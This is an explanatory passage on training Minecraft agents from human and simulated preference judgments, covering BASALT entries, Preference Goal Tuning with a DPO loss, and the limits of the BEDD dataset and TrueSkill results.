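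Short clips also make it easier for the model to connect a judgment to something specific, such as pouring the water, because a five-second clip has only 100 frames. A five-minute attempt has 6,000, and a judgment on two such attempts doesn't show which frames mattered.

Most five-second clips of FindCave would show a player crossing a plain, and the judge couldn't tell which player was about to find a cave. A clip of house-building may show a neat wall but not that the player took the wood from a neighbour's house. The Boltzmann formula also assumes that people add up how good each moment is. They may instead judge whether the player is acting sensibly, and prefer someone walking towards a cave to someone standing idle inside one. A team with ten hours would probably do best to spend most of them on short clips and the rest on a few full attempts, though no BASALT team reported testing such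 a mix.

### Simulated judgments

A team can test whether its method works without using its ten hours. Shah and colleagues suggested developing methods on TreeChop, a MineRL task with a known reward, and having a program make the judgments. The program calculates the rewards for two attempts, converts them into probabilities with the Boltzmann formula, and uses those probabilities to choose one attempt at random. The agent receives only the choices, not the rewards.

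Suppose each log is worth one point and the agent collects three logs in one attempt and one in another. With $\beta = 1$, the simulated judge prefers the better attempt 88% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$, this falls to 73% (calculations). Because the judges are simulated, a researcher could train the same agent with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 judgments from careful or careless judges and pay only for computing. The researcher could then use the true reward to check whether the agent improved.

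This would have been a useful test for NotYourRL. If its agent had failed to chop more trees after training on thousands of accurate simulated judgments, the reinforcement learning would have been at fault. If the agent had succeeded, the rules for labelling clips would have been the more likely problem.

Simulated judges are easier to learn from than people because their mistakes are random, whereas people may share a bias. The basic formula for simulating judges also produces no draws. Chopping trees doesn't involve taste, so success at TreeChop would be weak evidence of how many judgments an agent needs to learn to make a scenic waterfall.

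Milani and colleagues later added ObtainDiamondShovel, a harder task with a known reward, to the BASALT benchmark, partly to help people develop reward models. In the 2022 competition, making the shovel earned 2,048 points. With a gap that large and $\beta = 1$, a simulated judge would almost never misjudge which player had succeeded. Imitating human error would require a much smaller $\beta$.

### Real preferences in the 2022 competition

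KAIROS, the 2021 winner, returned in 2022 with an agent that did learn from human judgments. While the agent was still training, people compared videos of it attempting the tasks. KAIROS used their choices to train a reward model built on VPT's network.

The agent learned from the demonstrations and the reward model at the same time. One part of its training used IQ-Learn, the method Obsidian had used the year before, to favour actions like the demonstrators'. Another part favoured actions with a high predicted reward. Two penalties kept the agent from differing too much from the demonstrations or changing too much between rounds.

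KAIROS scored −0.36 on average, compared with −0.32 for the cloning baseline, so real judgments do not guarantee the improvement that NotYourRL had expected. But Milani and colleagues don't report how many judgments KAIROS collected, and the leaderboard has no version of its agent trained without them. The judgments might have helped an agent that would otherwise have scored lower. The competition's advisers gave KAIROS a research prize despite its score.

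A second team, KABasalt, also aimed to train a reward model on preferences, but most of its work went into making VPT compatible with existing software for imitation and reinforcement learning. Its score of −0.38 is therefore poor evidence of how well training on preferences works.

### Tuning the goal instead of the agent

*Preference Goal Tuning* (Zhao, Lian and colleagues, 2024) needs no reward model. It uses GROOT and STEVE-1, agents that convert an instruction into a list of numbers representing the goal, and adjusts only those numbers, leaving the agent's weights unchanged. For GROOT, this means adjusting 512 numbers instead of 86 million weights.

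The agent first attempts a task many times with an ordinary instruction. A program scores the attempts and keeps the 180 best and 180 worst (an appendix to the paper gives 150 of each). Training then pairs good attempts with bad ones at random and looks for a goal that makes the actions in the good attempts more likely and those in the bad attempts less likely. The loss comes from Direct Preference Optimization, a method for training language models:

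$$L(g) = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = \log\frac{\pi_g(\tau^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau^+)} - \log\frac{\pi_g(\tau^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau^-)}$$

Here $\tau^+$ is the good attempt and $\tau^-$ the bad one. $\pi_g(\tau)$ is the product of the probabilities that the agent assigns to each action in an attempt when given goal $g$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)$ is the same product for the original goal. This is the Boltzmann formula again, with an attempt's reward replaced by the change in its likelihood.

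Small changes in the probability of each action add up over an attempt. Suppose a new goal makes each of 200 actions in the good attempt 1% more likely and each of 200 in the bad attempt 1% less likely. With the researchers' $\beta$ of 0.6, the probability assigned to the correct preference rises from 50% to about 92% (calculation).

The table shows the gains across 17 tasks, relative to each agent's performance with the original goal. The medians are calculated from the paper's results for each task and leave out tasks where the original agent never succeeded.

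| | GROOT | STEVE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain in familiar settings | 72.0% | 81.6% |
| Median gain in familiar settings | 34% | 30% |
| Average gain in changed settings | 73.8% | 36.9% |
| Median gain in changed settings | 21% | 33% |

The medians are a better guide than the averages, which are dominated by a few tasks with very low starting scores. On one task, GROOT's success rate rose from 1.2% to 7.4%. This 517% gain accounts for 30 of the 72 points in GROOT's average gain (calculation). More typically, GROOT's success rate at mining obsidian rose from 42.0% to 57.2%.

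The bad attempts were important to this. When Zhao and colleagues adjusted the goal by behavioural cloning on the good attempts alone, success at mining obsidian fell to 18.2%. Cloning also lowered performance on two of the three other tasks. The agent apparently learned which of its common habits to give up from the contrast between good and bad attempts, not from the good ones alone.

Adjusting so few numbers also made the agent less likely to memorise its surroundings. The researchers compared tuning only the goal with training all 86 million weights on the same preferences. When they changed the world or the starting conditions, tuning only the goal did better on all six tasks. In mining obsidian, for example, it succeeded 8.2% of the time, compared with 6.0% for full training. Full training did better at this task in familiar settings, with 62.2% success.

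The method can't teach an agent something it never does by chance, such as building a house, because there would be no good attempts to learn from. STEVE-1 scored zero on two tasks before and after tuning.

### The one test with human rankings

Programs supplied the preferences for all 17 tasks. Zhao and colleagues left out building tasks because the game has no reward for them, so their main results don't cover the kind of task where human judgment is most useful.

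In the only experiment that used human judges, they ranked GROOT's attempts to climb a hill. The researchers limited training to 40 good and 40 bad attempts, citing the cost of labour. Judges then compared the resulting agents. GROOT's TrueSkill rating rose from 24.8 to 26.0 in familiar settings (uncertainty of about 0.9 on each rating) and from 25.1 to 26.0 in changed settings (about 1.2).

Both gains are smaller than the combined uncertainty of the two ratings. With TrueSkill's usual settings, an agent with a 1.2-point lead would win about 58% of decided matches, and confirming an advantage that small would take roughly 150 such matches (calculations). Zhao and colleagues say they have little confidence in the ranking, but take the result as a sign that the method can work on subjective tasks.

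Although the method uses pairs, people only have to sort attempts into good and bad. Once they have sorted 80 attempts into 40 good and 40 bad, a program can match each good attempt with each bad one to form 1,600 pairs (calculation). These pairs contain less information than 1,600 separate judgments would, since they never compare two good attempts, but for a small budget this is an efficient use of the judges' time.

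| Agent | Who supplied the preferences | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotYourRL, 2021 | Program, by rule | Not reported | No visible improvement |
| KAIROS, 2022 | People | Not reported | −0.36, against −0.32 for the cloning baseline |
| GROOT and STEVE-1 with tuned goals, 17 tasks | Program, from rewards | 180 good and 180 bad attempts per task | Median gains of 34% and 30% in familiar settings |
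| GROOT with a tuned goal, hill climbing | People | 40 good and 40 bad attempts | 1.2 TrueSkill points, within the uncertainty |

None of these projects varied the number of human judgments. The hill-climbing agent learned from fewer attempts than the others, but its task and source of preferences were also different, so the comparison doesn't show what more human input would have achieved. One of the reward models that Ye and colleagues tested was based on 180,000 human annotations, but it doesn't show this either, because it was for improving generated video, not an agent's play.

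### Could BEDD's judgments train a reward model?

BEDD contains 3,049 judgments, about as many as ten hours of five-second clips would produce. Milani and colleagues published an example agent with the dataset, but it learns only from the demonstrations. It is unclear whether anyone has since trained a reward model on the judgments.

The judgments cover fewer videos than their number suggests. Seventeen players each attempted a task in ten worlds, which makes about 170 videos per task (calculation), and each video appears in several judgments. A model trained on these judgments could do well by recognising the two human experts, who nearly always won. That would repeat NotYourRL's mistake with real judgments. Testing the model only on pairs of algorithms, with all the videos of one algorithm held back from training, would show whether it had learned more than to recognise the experts.

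The videos also come from the worlds that the benchmark reserves for evaluation. If a reward model were trained on these videos and then used to train an agent, the agent would have an unfair advantage in those worlds. Its developers would need to test it in new worlds and pay for new judgments.
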